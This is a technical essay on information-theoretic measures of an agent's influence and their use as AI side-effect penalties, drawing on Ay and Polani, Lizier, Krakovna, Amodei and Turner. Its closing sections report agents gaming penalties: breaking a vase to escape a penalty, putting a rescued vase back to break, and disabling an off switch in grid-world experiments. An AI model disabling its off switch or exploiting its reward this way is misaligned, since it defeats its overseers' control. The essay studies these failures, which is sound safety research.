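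A policy can be deterministic without being constant. Suppose a controller opens a floodgate exactly when the river is high, which is half the time, and the gate alone determines whether a meadow floods. With nothing imposed, the flow from gate to meadow is 1 bit. With the river level imposed, it is 0 bits. In general, if the agent always takes the action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$, then $p(a \mid do(s))$ is 1 for that action and 0 for every other, and each term of the flow becomes

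$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(\pi(s), s))}{p(y \mid do(\pi(s), s))} = 0$$

Once an analyst sets every variable that a deterministic agent responds to, the information flow from the agent is zero, whatever the agent does to the world. Transfer entropy conditional on the same variables is also zero. The controller's empowerment over the meadow is still 1 bit at either river level, because the controller could open or close the gate.

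Adding randomness to the controller's decisions does not solve this. If the analyst reverses a tenth of them, the flow with the river level imposed rises to 0.469 bits, but that figure comes from the analyst's choice of one tenth. It would be the same whether the controller always flooded the meadow when it could or never did.

The problem extends to language model agents. Song and colleagues estimate a quantity that is conditional on the current state, so it is 0 bits when that state fully determines the agent's actions. In their tests, they gave the agents goals to elicit diverse behaviour. These goals varied between runs and were not part of the state, so the actions varied as well. A low score for an agent that always pursues the same goal could therefore mean that it has little effect, or only that it is consistent.

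### Two systems that look identical

Suppose two lamps always show opposite states and both switch at every step, with either equally likely to be lit at the start. Ay and Polani point out that two different mechanisms could produce this sequence. Each lamp might copy the other's previous state, in which case each controls the other completely, or each might invert its own previous state, in which case neither affects the other.

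| Measure from right lamp to left lamp, in bits | Lamps copy each other | Lamps invert themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, left lamp's present state imposed | 1 | 0 |
| Empowerment, if an agent sets the right lamp | 1 | 0 |

Transfer entropy from the right lamp to the left is 0 bits under both mechanisms because the left lamp's present state already determines its next one. To find the information flow, suppose someone sets the left lamp. The right lamp is still lit half the time, since setting one lamp has no immediate effect on the other. If the lamps copy each other, the left lamp's next state will match the right lamp's present state, so the flow is 1 bit. If each lamp inverts itself, the left lamp's next state will be the opposite of the one it was set to, whatever the right lamp's state, so the flow is 0 bits.

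The result depends on how much history the analyst imposes. Ay and Polani write the flow with the left lamp's entire past imposed. Taken literally, that gives 0 bits for the copying lamps as well, from the second step on, because setting the left lamp's previous state also sets the right lamp, which copies it. The right lamp, like the floodgate controller, then responds deterministically to something the analyst has fixed. The 1 bit that Ay and Polani report requires imposing only the left lamp's present state.

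Janzing and colleagues cut the copying example down to a single arrow and find that transfer entropy is still 0 bits where common sense requires 1. They add that a little noise makes the value positive without making it right. A model by Ay makes it possible to calculate how wrong it is. A driver inverts its own state at every step, and a follower takes the opposite of the driver's last state. Both make errors, independently and equally often. With one step of history for transfer entropy, and with the follower's present state imposed for information flow, the values from driver to follower are as follows:

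| Error rate | Transfer entropy, bits | Information flow, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

At an error rate of 50%, the driver has no effect and both measures are correctly zero. As errors become rarer, the driver's control improves and the information flow rises to 1 bit. Transfer entropy rises at first but then falls back to zero, because a follower that makes few errors becomes predictable from its own past. Using a longer history could only lower transfer entropy further. This is worse than a constant underestimate, because an analyst who used transfer entropy to compare an agent with a 10% error rate to one with a 1% error rate would conclude that the less reliable agent had three times as much influence.

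### A cellular automaton with a known rule

The lamps could seem contrived, but the same thing happens in the cellular automaton that Lizier and Prokopenko studied, which follows an update rule known as rule 54. The table sets out their figures for what each cell contributes to its right-hand neighbour's next state:

| Measure | History length | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent transfer entropy | 16 | 0.080 |
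| Complete transfer entropy | 16 | 0.193 |
| Complete transfer entropy | 1 | 0.521 |
| Information flow | (present state imposed) | 0.523 |

The measured flow is about the size that rule 54 implies. Under this rule, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next state if the right neighbour is 0, and has no effect otherwise. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* proves that setting one input of a deterministic binary cell by a fair coin toss conveys exactly 1 bit if the two settings lead to different results, and 0 bits otherwise. If cells were 0 half the time, the flow would therefore be half a bit. The measured figure is slightly higher because 0 is slightly more common than 1.

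Lizier and Prokopenko also calculated the contribution of each update, which shows where the low transfer entropy comes from. Most of the row is a background pattern that repeats every few steps, and small disturbances called gliders travel across it. In the background, transfer entropy with the long history is almost zero because 16 past states are enough to predict the next one, but information flow stays high. The longest background cycle lasts four steps, which is more than a single binary cell could produce alone, so the cells must be influencing one another to sustain the pattern.

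Transfer entropy is very large at the gliders, reaching 9.22 bits for some single updates. That value means the outcome was about 600 times as probable given the source and the cell's own past as it was given that past alone. Information flow is about the same at the gliders as in the background, since the same rule operates in both. Lizier and Prokopenko regard both results as correct because the two measures capture different things. They prefer transfer entropy for finding where something unexpected arrives. However, the influence of an agent that keeps its surroundings in a steady pattern lies in the background.

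The experiment also tested the cell two places away from the target, which cannot affect it in one time step. Its apparent transfer entropy was still similar to that of an adjacent cell, because the cell was correlated with a real cause. Lizier and Prokopenko attribute this to misapplying the measure, since they advise using it only with sources that can affect the target. Their defence is fair, but it requires the analyst to know the causes beforehand. Complete transfer entropy was correctly zero, like the information flow, and could be calculated from the observations alone.

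### When complete transfer entropy can stand in for information flow

The agreement between 0.521 and 0.523 bits is attractive, because complete transfer entropy needs no intervention. To see when it will recur, let $s$ stand for the target's other direct causes, including any of its own past states that affect it directly. Complete transfer entropy conditional on exactly these is

$$T^c = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a p(a \mid s) \sum_y p(y \mid a, s) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid a, s)}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s)\, p(y \mid a', s)}$$

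Replacing $p(y \mid a, s)$ with $p(y \mid do(a, s))$ and $p(a \mid s)$ with $p(a \mid do(s))$ in the formula for complete transfer entropy gives information flow. Complete transfer entropy can approximate information flow when each new distribution is close to the one it replaces.

The outcome probabilities stay the same if $s$ contains all the other direct causes and the record includes every combination of $a$ and $s$ that matters. In the decoy button example, $s$ must therefore include the coin. Tian and colleagues call choosing the variables in $s$ a critical challenge in practice. Leaving one out can create the appearance of influence where there is none, and a combination that never occurs can hide a real cause, as in the short circuit example.

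The action probabilities, which are easier to overlook, are the same whether $s$ is observed or imposed if the source is correlated with $s$ only because it responds to $s$. This condition holds for an agent without memory that acts on a fully recorded state, and complete transfer entropy then equals the flow with that state imposed. It fails for the lamps that copy each other, because their shared past makes the right lamp always the opposite of the left one. As a result, $p(a \mid s)$ puts all its weight on one value, while $p(a \mid do(s))$ is one half for each. This difference alone makes the transfer entropy 0 bits when the flow is 1 bit.

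In rule 54 a cell's neighbours are evidently close to independent when the analyst considers only the present state, which is why the substitute worked. It stops working when the analyst adds 15 more past states, because these have no direct effect on the cell's next state but do predict what the neighbour will do in the background pattern. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore advise including only the past states that affect the target directly. Even then, they describe the result as a way of inferring causal effect, not as an exact measure of it.

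### Empowerment from a log

Information flow avoids the decoy because its definition contains only interventional probabilities. Empowerment avoids it for the same reason, and the maximum in its definition offers no protection of its own. If an analyst fills the channel with observed probabilities, the capacity can be entirely an artefact:

| System | Capacity using observed probabilities, bits | Empowerment, bits |
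|---|---|---|
| Decoy button | 1 | 0 |
| Working button, pressed half or 90% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| Working button, always pressed | cannot be calculated | 1 |
| Lamps that copy each other | 1 | 1 |
| Lamps that invert themselves | 1 | 0 |

In the observed channel for the decoy, "pressed" always goes with "lit" and "not pressed" with "dark". The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would correctly compute a capacity of 1 bit for this channel, but no such causal channel exists. If the agent always presses, the log has no steps with the button up, so half of the channel cannot be estimated. An agent that uses its sensors rarely meets the conditions that Salge and colleagues set for using observed data.

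*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for estimating potential empowerment from recorded behaviour alone. The record consists of states, actions and next states, and the policy that produced them may be unknown. The method learns where each of a fixed number of skills would lead, and adjusts the skills to make those outcomes as easy to tell apart as possible. Because it searches for better behaviour than the record contains, its estimate can exceed the influence the agent actually used.

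But the method assumes that each recorded next state resulted from the recorded state and action. This is correct when the state includes every common cause, as it can in the simulated environments where Garg and colleagues tested the method. Given a log of only the decoy button and the lamp, the method would learn one skill for lighting the lamp and another for keeping it dark, although the agent has neither skill. The method also penalises skills that stray far from the recorded actions, and if the agent always presses the button in the log, there is no evidence about what releasing it would do.

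Whether a published empowerment figure measures influence depends on where its outcome probabilities came from. Researchers get an interventional channel by having the agent act at random or by overwriting its choices in a simulator. Analysts can get one from a log only where they can use back-door adjustment. Researchers who have a simulator can also test an estimator by adding a decoy action that copies a hidden input. They make the input affect the outcome but give the decoy no effect, so any bits the estimator assigns to the decoy come from correlation.

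## Whether the bits measure what an agent produces

Ay and Polani hoped that information flow would show how far each player in a game is "responsible" for a cooperative or hostile outcome. An estimate can pass the decoy test without showing this. An agent may have real influence over whether vases break without having broken a particular one, or it may have broken a vase that was about to break anyway. Responsibility in the ordinary sense seems to involve production, but every calculation so far has tested dependence.

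### Three principles of production

Hall offers only a tentative analysis of production, the relation of helping to bring something about, but argues that it obeys three principles, all of which dependence breaks:

- Transitivity: if one event produces a second, and the second produces a third, then the first produces the third.
- Locality: an unbroken chain of events through space and time links a producer to its effect.
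- Intrinsicness: whether one event produces another depends on the process between them and the laws of nature, and not on what else is happening nearby.

Information flow can also be positive at each step of a causal chain but zero from the first step to the last. In one of Hall's examples, Billy sees Suzy about to throw a rock at a window and runs to stop her, but he trips over a root and the window breaks. The breaking depends on the trip, and the trip depends on Billy's having set out, but it would be silly to say that Billy helped to break the window by setting out to save it. Suppose Billy sets out on the toss of a fair coin and trips whenever he does. The flow from setting out to tripping is 1 bit. Forcing Billy to trip guarantees a broken window, while keeping him upright leaves it broken half the time, so the flow from the trip to the window is 0.31 bits. The flow from setting out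 to the window is 0 bits, because the window breaks whether or not he sets out.

Locality fails in a case that Hall calls double prevention. Suzy is flying a bomber, with Billy as her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy fighter hundreds of miles from her, and she bombs her target without knowing the fighter existed. If Billy had not fired, the fighter would have shot her down. If he decides whether to fire by tossing a fair coin, the information flow from his pulling the trigger to the bombing is 1 bit, although nothing travels from one to the other.

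The philosopher Phil Dowe would not call this causation. His *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* classes preventions and omissions as "quasi-causation", which is essentially the possibility of genuine causation. By that standard, holding someone's head under water does not cause the person's death, since it only keeps oxygen out. Dowe accepts this result and adds that the distinction matters only in metaphysics. Like genuine causes, quasi-causes serve as means to ends, explain what happened and arguably carry the same moral responsibility. Anyone assessing a robot that had jammed a sprinkler would count the fire. Double prevention is therefore a poor reason to reject a measure of influence.

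### Marks, conserved quantities and transmitted information

Hall's principles describe how production behaves but not what it consists of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon long held that a causal process is one that can transmit a mark. Suppose a spotlight rotates in the middle of a round building. A red filter held in the beam turns the light red from there to the wall. A filter held at the wall turns the sweeping spot red there, but the spot is white again once it moves on. On Salmon's view, the beam is therefore a causal process, while the moving spot only looks like one.

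Injecting noise into a variable and looking for it downstream is a test of the same kind. Salmon, like Ay and Polani, compares the method to a radioactive tracer. *Causality without Counterfactuals* (Salmon, 1994) retells an objection by Nancy Cartwright that shows the difficulty of using the method to define causation. Just before the spot reaches the filter at the wall, someone fits a red lens to the spotlight. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red afterwards, but only because of the lens. To exclude such cases, Salmon had to require that the spot would have stayed white without the filter.

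Information flow gets Cartwright's case right, because a filter inserted at random would share 0 bits with the later colour of the spot. But it does this by comparing what happens with and without the filter, which is a test of dependence. Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that the whole mark theory collapses into a counterfactual theory, one about what would have happened otherwise. Salmon gave up the mark theory and came to hold that the capacity to transmit a mark is only a symptom that a process is transmitting something else, though marking remains a useful way to trace processes.

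Salmon turned to Dowe's theory, which defines causation in terms of conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity. A causal interaction is a crossing of two such paths where the objects exchange some of that quantity. Salmon imagines a baseball and a nitrogen molecule striking a window at almost the same moment. After the window shatters, the ball and the flying glass together have about as much momentum as the ball had before the collision, and vastly more than the molecule had. We can tell from the momentum that the ball broke the window, without asking what would have happened if the ball had not been there.

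Bits can't be accounted for in this way. An agent can send the same bit to ten machines and still have it, whereas a ball that has given all its momentum to one window has none left for the next. Nor can anyone trace the staircase light's one bit to either switch. Ay and Polani contrasted information with water, noting that information is not additive and therefore not conserved.

It is hard to say which conserved quantity a rumour passes to a share price, or what a missing guard rail could pass to a falling hiker. In *Why Theories of Causality Need Production*, Illari (2011) sees applicability and absences as the main weaknesses of existing accounts of production, and proposes to treat production as the transmission of information. The proposal builds on John Collier's view that causation is the transfer of information.

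Two gaps keep the three measures from supplying the amounts for such an account. The first is between carrying information and transmitting it. *Signals that make a difference* argues that the philosopher Brian Skyrms's measure captures how much information signals carry but not how it flows through a network, and that a measure of flow has to treat the network as causal. Information flow and empowerment already do this. The second gap is that production relates one particular event to another, whereas all three measures average over events that might have happened.

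### Two robots and one vase

In Hall's standard case of production without dependence, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

In this example, two robots face a new vase in every trial. Each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to throw a ball at the vase. Neither ever misses, and the first robot's ball is faster. If both throw, the first robot breaks the vase and the second robot's ball flies through the space where the vase had been. For a trial in which both throw, the table shows each measure's value for each robot's influence on whether the vase ends up broken.

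| Measure, in bits | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Information flow | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Information flow, other robot's choice imposed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empowerment, other robot's choice unknown | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Empowerment, other robot certain to throw | 0 | 0 |

The vase always breaks if a robot throws, and it breaks half the time if that robot holds back. This is the same channel as the lamp that either a button or a coin could light. Transfer entropy equals information flow here because the robots toss separate coins, so their choices have no common cause. If the other robot's choice is also imposed, the information flow is 1 bit when the other robot holds back and 0 bits when it throws, which averages to half a bit.

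Any formula that uses only the throws and the final state of the vase must give both robots the same value. Whether the vase breaks depends on each throw in the same way, so exchanging the robots leaves every probability unchanged, even though it changes which robot breaks the vase.

If the robots throw at different rates, their values differ, but the robot that breaks the vase less often can have the higher value. Suppose the first robot still throws half the time and the second throws nine times in ten. The second robot's information flow is 0.19 bits and the first's is 0.05, although the first breaks the vase in 50% of trials and the second in 45%.

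The vase example also shows that information flow violates the principle of intrinsicness. The first robot has 1 bit of influence over the vase if the second robot is off and 0 bits if the second is certain to throw, even though the same ball hits the vase in the same way in both cases.

For some purposes, such as deciding which robot to restrain, 0 bits is the right answer, because stopping either robot alone would not have saved the vase. But it doesn't help an owner who wants to know which robot broke the vase. The flow from the two robots together is 0.811 bits, so an analyst who treats them as a single source will not miss their influence.

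### Describing the event in more detail

A finer description that includes when the vase breaks might help. The first robot's throw affects that time even if the second robot also throws, so the flow from the first robot's choice to the moment of breaking is 1 bit when the second robot's throw is imposed. The flow from the second robot's choice is 0 bits when the first robot's throw is imposed.

Hall rejects this strategy for two reasons. First, a gust of wind that nudges Suzy's rock also changes exactly how and when the bottle shatters, but the wind does not shatter it. Second, something can produce an effect without affecting its timing. In a variation that Hall credits to Steve Yablo, Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors and an engine, which would break the bottle at the same instant and in the same way if Suzy's rock strayed at all. Suzy's rock stays on course and breaks the bottle,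 but nothing about the shattering depends on her throw. If the second robot had such a ball, the flow from the first robot to the moment of breaking would fall to 0 bits.

A better strategy is to add variables for which ball hits the vase. In the trial, the second robot's ball did not hit. Imposing that fact makes the vase depend entirely on the first robot, whose flow is now 1 bit. If we instead impose the fact that the first robot's ball hit, the second robot's flow is 0 bits. Hall discusses a similar idea, in which a continuous chain of events must link the cause to its effect, but the effect need depend on that chain only under the assumption that certain other events had not occurred.

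This gives the right answer even with the Smart Rock. However, the analyst had to record which ball hit the vase before calculating anything, and anyone with that record already knows which robot broke it, so the calculation only expresses a known answer in bits. Analysts studying an agent in a simulator or on a computer system should therefore log the steps between action and outcome, because data on actions and outcomes alone cannot replace them.

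### Measures for single events

Averaging is the easiest of these problems to remove. Lizier and Prokopenko define a local, or pointwise, information flow by taking the logarithm for one event and leaving out the average. With nothing imposed, it is

$$f(x \to y) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, p(y \mid do(x'))}$$

When both robots throw, each gets $\log_2 \frac{1}{3/4} \approx 0.415$ bits. With the other robot's throw imposed, each gets 0 bits. The calculation now covers a single trial, but it still compares a throw with its alternative, and the robots are alike in that respect.

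Pointwise values can be negative. If only the second robot throws, the first gets −0.585 bits, because the vase is less likely to break when the first robot does not throw. That value is easy to interpret, but a negative value is harder to interpret when a drug saves most patients and kills one through an allergy. The pointwise flow from the drug to that death is negative, although the drug produced it. Lizier and Prokopenko also warn that averaging the pointwise values over a record does not give the information flow, which includes combinations of events that may never have occurred.

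Schamberg and Coleman (2018), in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*, separate three questions that are easy to run together. Does dieting affect weight? Did eating salad make this person lose weight? Which diets tell us most about the weight loss that will follow? Averages such as transfer entropy address the question about dieting in general. Schamberg and Coleman find no clear way to answer the question about one person's salad with information theory, partly because of the negative values, so they built a measure for the question about which diets matter most. For an action $x$ and the rest of the record $h$, it is

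$$C(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x, h) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x, h)}{p(y \mid h)}$$

This sample-path measure covers one particular action but averages over everything that could have followed it, and it is never negative. It is good at finding rare actions with large effects. Schamberg and Coleman give the example of a gambler who gets tips on horse races. An average over all races only shows whether to bet on every race or stay at home, while the sample-path measure shows which races are worth a bet. The standard version uses observed probabilities, so it would give the decoy button 1 bit. Schamberg and Coleman also describe a version that replaces $p(y \mid x, h)$ with the probability of $y$ when someone forces the action, and that version gives the decoy 0 bits.

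In the trial with the vase, both robots get 0.415 bits if $h$ leaves out the other robot's throw, and 0 bits if $h$ includes it. Neither result is a failure by the measure's own standard, because it was never meant to link one cause to one effect. Schamberg and Coleman note that making this link requires a counterfactual, which uses what happened to work out what would have happened under a different action. But even a perfect counterfactual would not settle the matter here, because the vase would still have broken if the first robot had held back.

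### Measures that divide up the information

The other two proposals still average over events, but they try to assign each bit to the right source. One is the measure by Ay that needs no intervention and merges input values the output never distinguishes. If $\hat p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of the output given the merged class that contains $x$, the flow from $X$ to $Z$ is

$$I(X \to Z) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_z \hat p(z \mid x) \log_2 \frac{\hat p(z \mid x)}{p(z)}$$

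The second input $Y$ gets the rest of $I(X,Y;Z)$. The measure works well when correlation is the problem. In Ay's model of a driver and a follower, it agrees with information flow at every error rate.

The vase example has nothing to merge, because throwing and holding back lead to different outcomes whenever the other robot holds back. The robot counted first gets 0.311 bits and the other gets 0.5, for a total of 0.811. Counting the robots in the order their balls arrive would therefore give the larger share to the one that missed. Ay also defines a stricter version, which credits an input only with information it provides whatever the other inputs are. That version gives the robot counted first nothing and the other all 0.811 bits.

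#### What an agent adds and what it passes on

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, by Dominik Janzing and four other researchers at Amazon, addresses a different confusion. If train A is late, train B waits for it, and train C waits for B, how much of C's delay is B's doing? Bringing B in on time would remove the delay that B added and also the delay that it inherited from A. The paper proposes to count only what B added. It writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own,

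$$X_j = f_j(PA_j, N_j),$$

and then credits the variable with the information that its noise term gives about the outcome. That information depends on which other noise terms are already known, so the paper averages over every order in which someone could learn them. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. If two noise terms determine an outcome $Y$, the share of the first is

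$$\tfrac12 \left[ I(N_1;Y) + I(N_1;Y \mid N_2) \right]$$

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and a clerk passes the result to a machine, making a mistake one time in ten. The information flow from the clerk's message to the machine is 1 bit. The agent's intrinsic contribution to that bit is 0.77 and the clerk's is 0.23. If the clerk never makes mistakes, the agent contributes the whole bit. The contributions always add up to the total uncertainty about the outcome. This also removes the double counting in the staircase example, where each switch now contributes half a bit.

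Experimenters usually can't observe or set noise terms, so the paper describes an intervention that needs access only to the variable itself. The experimenter lets the clerk's input arrive as usual, then passes on a message with new random mistakes at the clerk's normal rate. Any bits that the new mistakes share with the outcome are the clerk's own contribution. The message still responds to its input in the usual way, so the system behaves as it did before. This partly answers Ay's worry that interventions disturb what they measure.

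For the vase, each robot's contribution is $\frac12(0.311 + 0.5) \approx 0.406$ bits. Adding variables that record which ball hits does not change this, because the throws fully determine them and they have no noise of their own. Intrinsic contributions can therefore distinguish an originator from a messenger, but they cannot distinguish a robot that broke a vase from one that was about to break it.

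They also require more knowledge than an experiment can provide. Suppose $Y$ is either a one-bit message $X$ encrypted with a random key, or just the key. In both cases $Y$ is a fair coin toss whatever value $X$ is set to, but $X$ contributes half a bit if $Y$ is the encrypted message and 0 bits if it is the key. The Amazon researchers defend this by arguing that a text contributes to its encrypted version even if nobody has the key. The defence is reasonable, but it means the analyst must know the mechanism and not just its results. The shares also depend on which variables are in the model, so the clerk gets credit for the whole bit if the analyst leaves out the agent.

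An agent that always responds to the same inputs in the same way adds no noise, so its contribution is zero, just as its information flow was zero when those inputs were imposed. The floodgate controller would get 0 bits for the flooded meadow, and the river would get 1. That may suit an engineer looking for the source of the variation, but not someone assessing the controller.

The paper's example of a bank shows how much this differs from empowerment. The driver of the van that carries the bank's money could steal it, and so has great influence over the bank's revenue. An account of what actually makes revenue vary would include theft by drivers only if it happened with significant probability.

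## Using the measures as side-effect penalties

A side-effect penalty has to make breaking a vase a worse plan than leaving it alone, but it does not have to identify which robot broke it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Its designer could deduct reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. A penalty on the robot's influence in general would work without such a list.

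### The penalised reward and the choices it forces

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the next state $s_{t+1}$ deviates from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A designer who wants to express $d$ in bits has to make five choices:

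- Source and target. The source is usually the agent's actions and the target some part of the world, such as the vase. The opposite direction, from the world to the agent's actions, gives a penalty on paying attention.
- Horizon. A robot three steps away from a vase has 0 bits of one-step empowerment over it, so a penalty on that quantity would not discourage the robot from approaching.
- Baseline. The designer must decide what to compare the actual state with, or whether to compare it with anything.
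- Sign. An agent can pay for having influence, for losing it, or for any change in it.
- Weight. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the penalty has to be small enough to leave omelettes worthwhile and large enough to make the agent walk around a vase.

Three baselines are common. The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for any deviation from the state in which it began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing. "Doing nothing" can be hard to define. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box is hardly passive. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans,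 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash.

### Four penalties on one vase

Suppose a robot spends ten steps within reach of a vase. Breaking the vase on the first step would open a shortcut worth 0.2 units of reward. The target is the state of the vase, intact or broken, and the horizon is one step. The robot has 1 bit of empowerment over an intact vase, because it can choose whether to break it, and 0 bits over a broken one, because it cannot mend it. In a second version, a child is about to knock the vase over on the first step, and the robot could stand in the way.

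The table gives the total penalty over the ten steps, as a multiple of $\beta$. The first three penalties apply at every step. The last applies once, to the information flow from the robot's first action to the final state of the vase.

| What the robot does | Empowerment remaining | Empowerment lost since the start | Empowerment lost compared with inaction | Realised flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
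| Leaves the vase alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks it | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin to decide | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Lets the child break it | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops the child | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a penalty on remaining empowerment, the robot is penalized most for leaving the vase alone. Breaking the vase avoids the penalty by removing the robot's ability to influence it, so any positive weight on the penalty gives the robot a reason to break the vase, even without the short cut.

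A penalty on empowerment lost since the start deters the robot from breaking the vase when $10\beta$ exceeds 0.2. But the penalty is the same if the child breaks it, so the robot also has a reason to get in the child's way. That may be welcome when the object is a vase, but the same penalty gives the robot a reason to stop a person from eating their dinner.

A penalty on realised flow has no effect on a robot that is certain to break the vase, because a source that never varies conveys no information. Always breaking the vase earns a reward of 0.2 with no penalty, while deciding by coin toss earns 0.1 on average and incurs a penalty of $\beta$. No weight makes leaving the vase alone the best plan, and a large one only trains the robot to break vases every time instead of at random. A penalty on transfer entropy from the robot's actions to the vase has the same defect.

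Comparing the robot's empowerment with what it would have had after doing nothing gives a sensible penalty in all five rows. The comparison is less reliable when an action closes some options and opens others.

### Objections to penalising empowerment

Amodei and colleagues discussed penalizing empowerment to keep agents out of positions from which they could easily do harm. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not bring a bucket of water into a room full of delicate electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there. Empowerment reflects what the robot could do with the water, whereas a measure of actual influence would not include the water if the robot didn't use it.

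They also explained why the idea would not work as it stood. In one of their examples, an agent breaks a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. In another, an agent has a button that can cut off electricity to a million houses. This agent has 1 bit of empowerment, since it can only press the button or not. An agent that can switch ten reading lamps separately has 10 bits and would receive ten times the penalty. Bits do not measure the stakes, as in the earlier example of the lamp and the dam. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

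Empowerment makes the opposite error, overstating the agent's influence, when somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does. The notes record each action perfectly, so empowerment is at its maximum even if nobody reads them. A designer can leave the notes out of the target, as with an action log, but has to know that they are harmless, which they might not be if a stock trader acts on them. Amodei and colleagues concluded that empowerment shows how much a simple measure can capture, and left better variants to later research.

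Krakovna and colleagues objected to penalizing empowerment lost compared with a baseline because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. Suppose a world has 11 states and the agent could reach 10 of them after doing nothing. Its action makes one of the 10 unreachable and the eleventh reachable. In a deterministic world its empowerment is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits either way, so the penalty is zero. In their example, an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase breaks at the end of the belt. The agent has saved the sushi and destroyed the vase, but its empowerment may be unchanged. Two years later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) repeated the objection and still saw no clear way to build an empowerment penalty that also avoids interference.

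*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) raises the separate objection that empowerment needs a fixed horizon, or number of steps, which is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts later rewards. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same argument with two kinds of example. In one, empowerment never converges as the horizon grows. This happens, for instance, when each step takes a robot from a hall into one of three rooms or from a room back to the hall. Starting in the hall, the robot has 1.58 bits of empowerment at every odd horizon and 0 bits at every even one. A designer who chose ten steps would conclude that the robot had no influence over where it went.

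In the other kind of example, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon although one offers more control. Suppose a robot passes one of two shelves on its first step and one of two doors on its second. In one building each shelf leads to a different door, and in another each shelf leads to both doors. Empowerment in both buildings is 1 bit after one step and 1 bit after two, but the robot can choose its shelf and door independently only in the second building. Turner notes that measuring the capacity from actions to whole paths might fix this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information to build a version of empowerment that counts whole paths, and it gives 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second.

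Turner prefers to define power as the average, over many possible goals, of how well the agent could do from its present state. This definition uses the agent's own discount rate, so it needs no horizon. Like empowerment, it has the weakness of counting options the agent could never find. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could in principle pick the winning numbers, but it would be odd to call that power. Turner suggests using the best plans the agent knows of instead. A penalty based on that measure would increase as the agent learns.

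These objections all rest on constructed examples. They show which bad plans an empowerment penalty would favour, but not how often an agent in training would find them.

### Penalties on lost options

Krakovna and colleagues avoid the problem of the swap by keeping track of individual states. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, with 1 for a state it is already in and 0 for one it can never reach. Relative reachability is the average loss compared with the baseline:

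$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. If $R$ records only whether the agent can reach a state at all, the swap in the world of 11 states now costs $1/11 \approx 0.09$, because gaining one state does not make up for losing another.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner introduced, compares values instead of states. The designer picks $n$ auxiliary reward functions, and $V_i(s)$ is the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect from state $s$. The penalty is the average change:

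$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| V_i(s_t) - V_i(s'_t) \right|$$

Turner found that this makes agents cautious even when the auxiliary rewards are random. It can also reflect how much is at stake, which a measure in bits cannot. If many of the auxiliary rewards depend on electricity, pressing the button that blacks out a million houses changes many values at once. But someone has to choose rewards that reflect what matters, and Lindner and colleagues argue that no current penalty removes this need. Some side effects are good and many are neutral, and the size of a change does not distinguish them from bad ones.

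#### What the experiments found

Unlike empowerment penalties, these penalties have been tested in experiments. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) trained a simple learning program in several small grid worlds. In one, a belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal with or without taking the sushi away. In another, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. In a third, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can be moved again. In the last, the agent can disable an off switch. The table shows what agents did under a version of relative reachability that also counts how long it takes to reach each state.

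| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes it from the customer | keeps it safe | keeps it movable | leaves it alone |
| Inaction | leaves it | saves it, then puts it back to break | keeps it movable | disables it |
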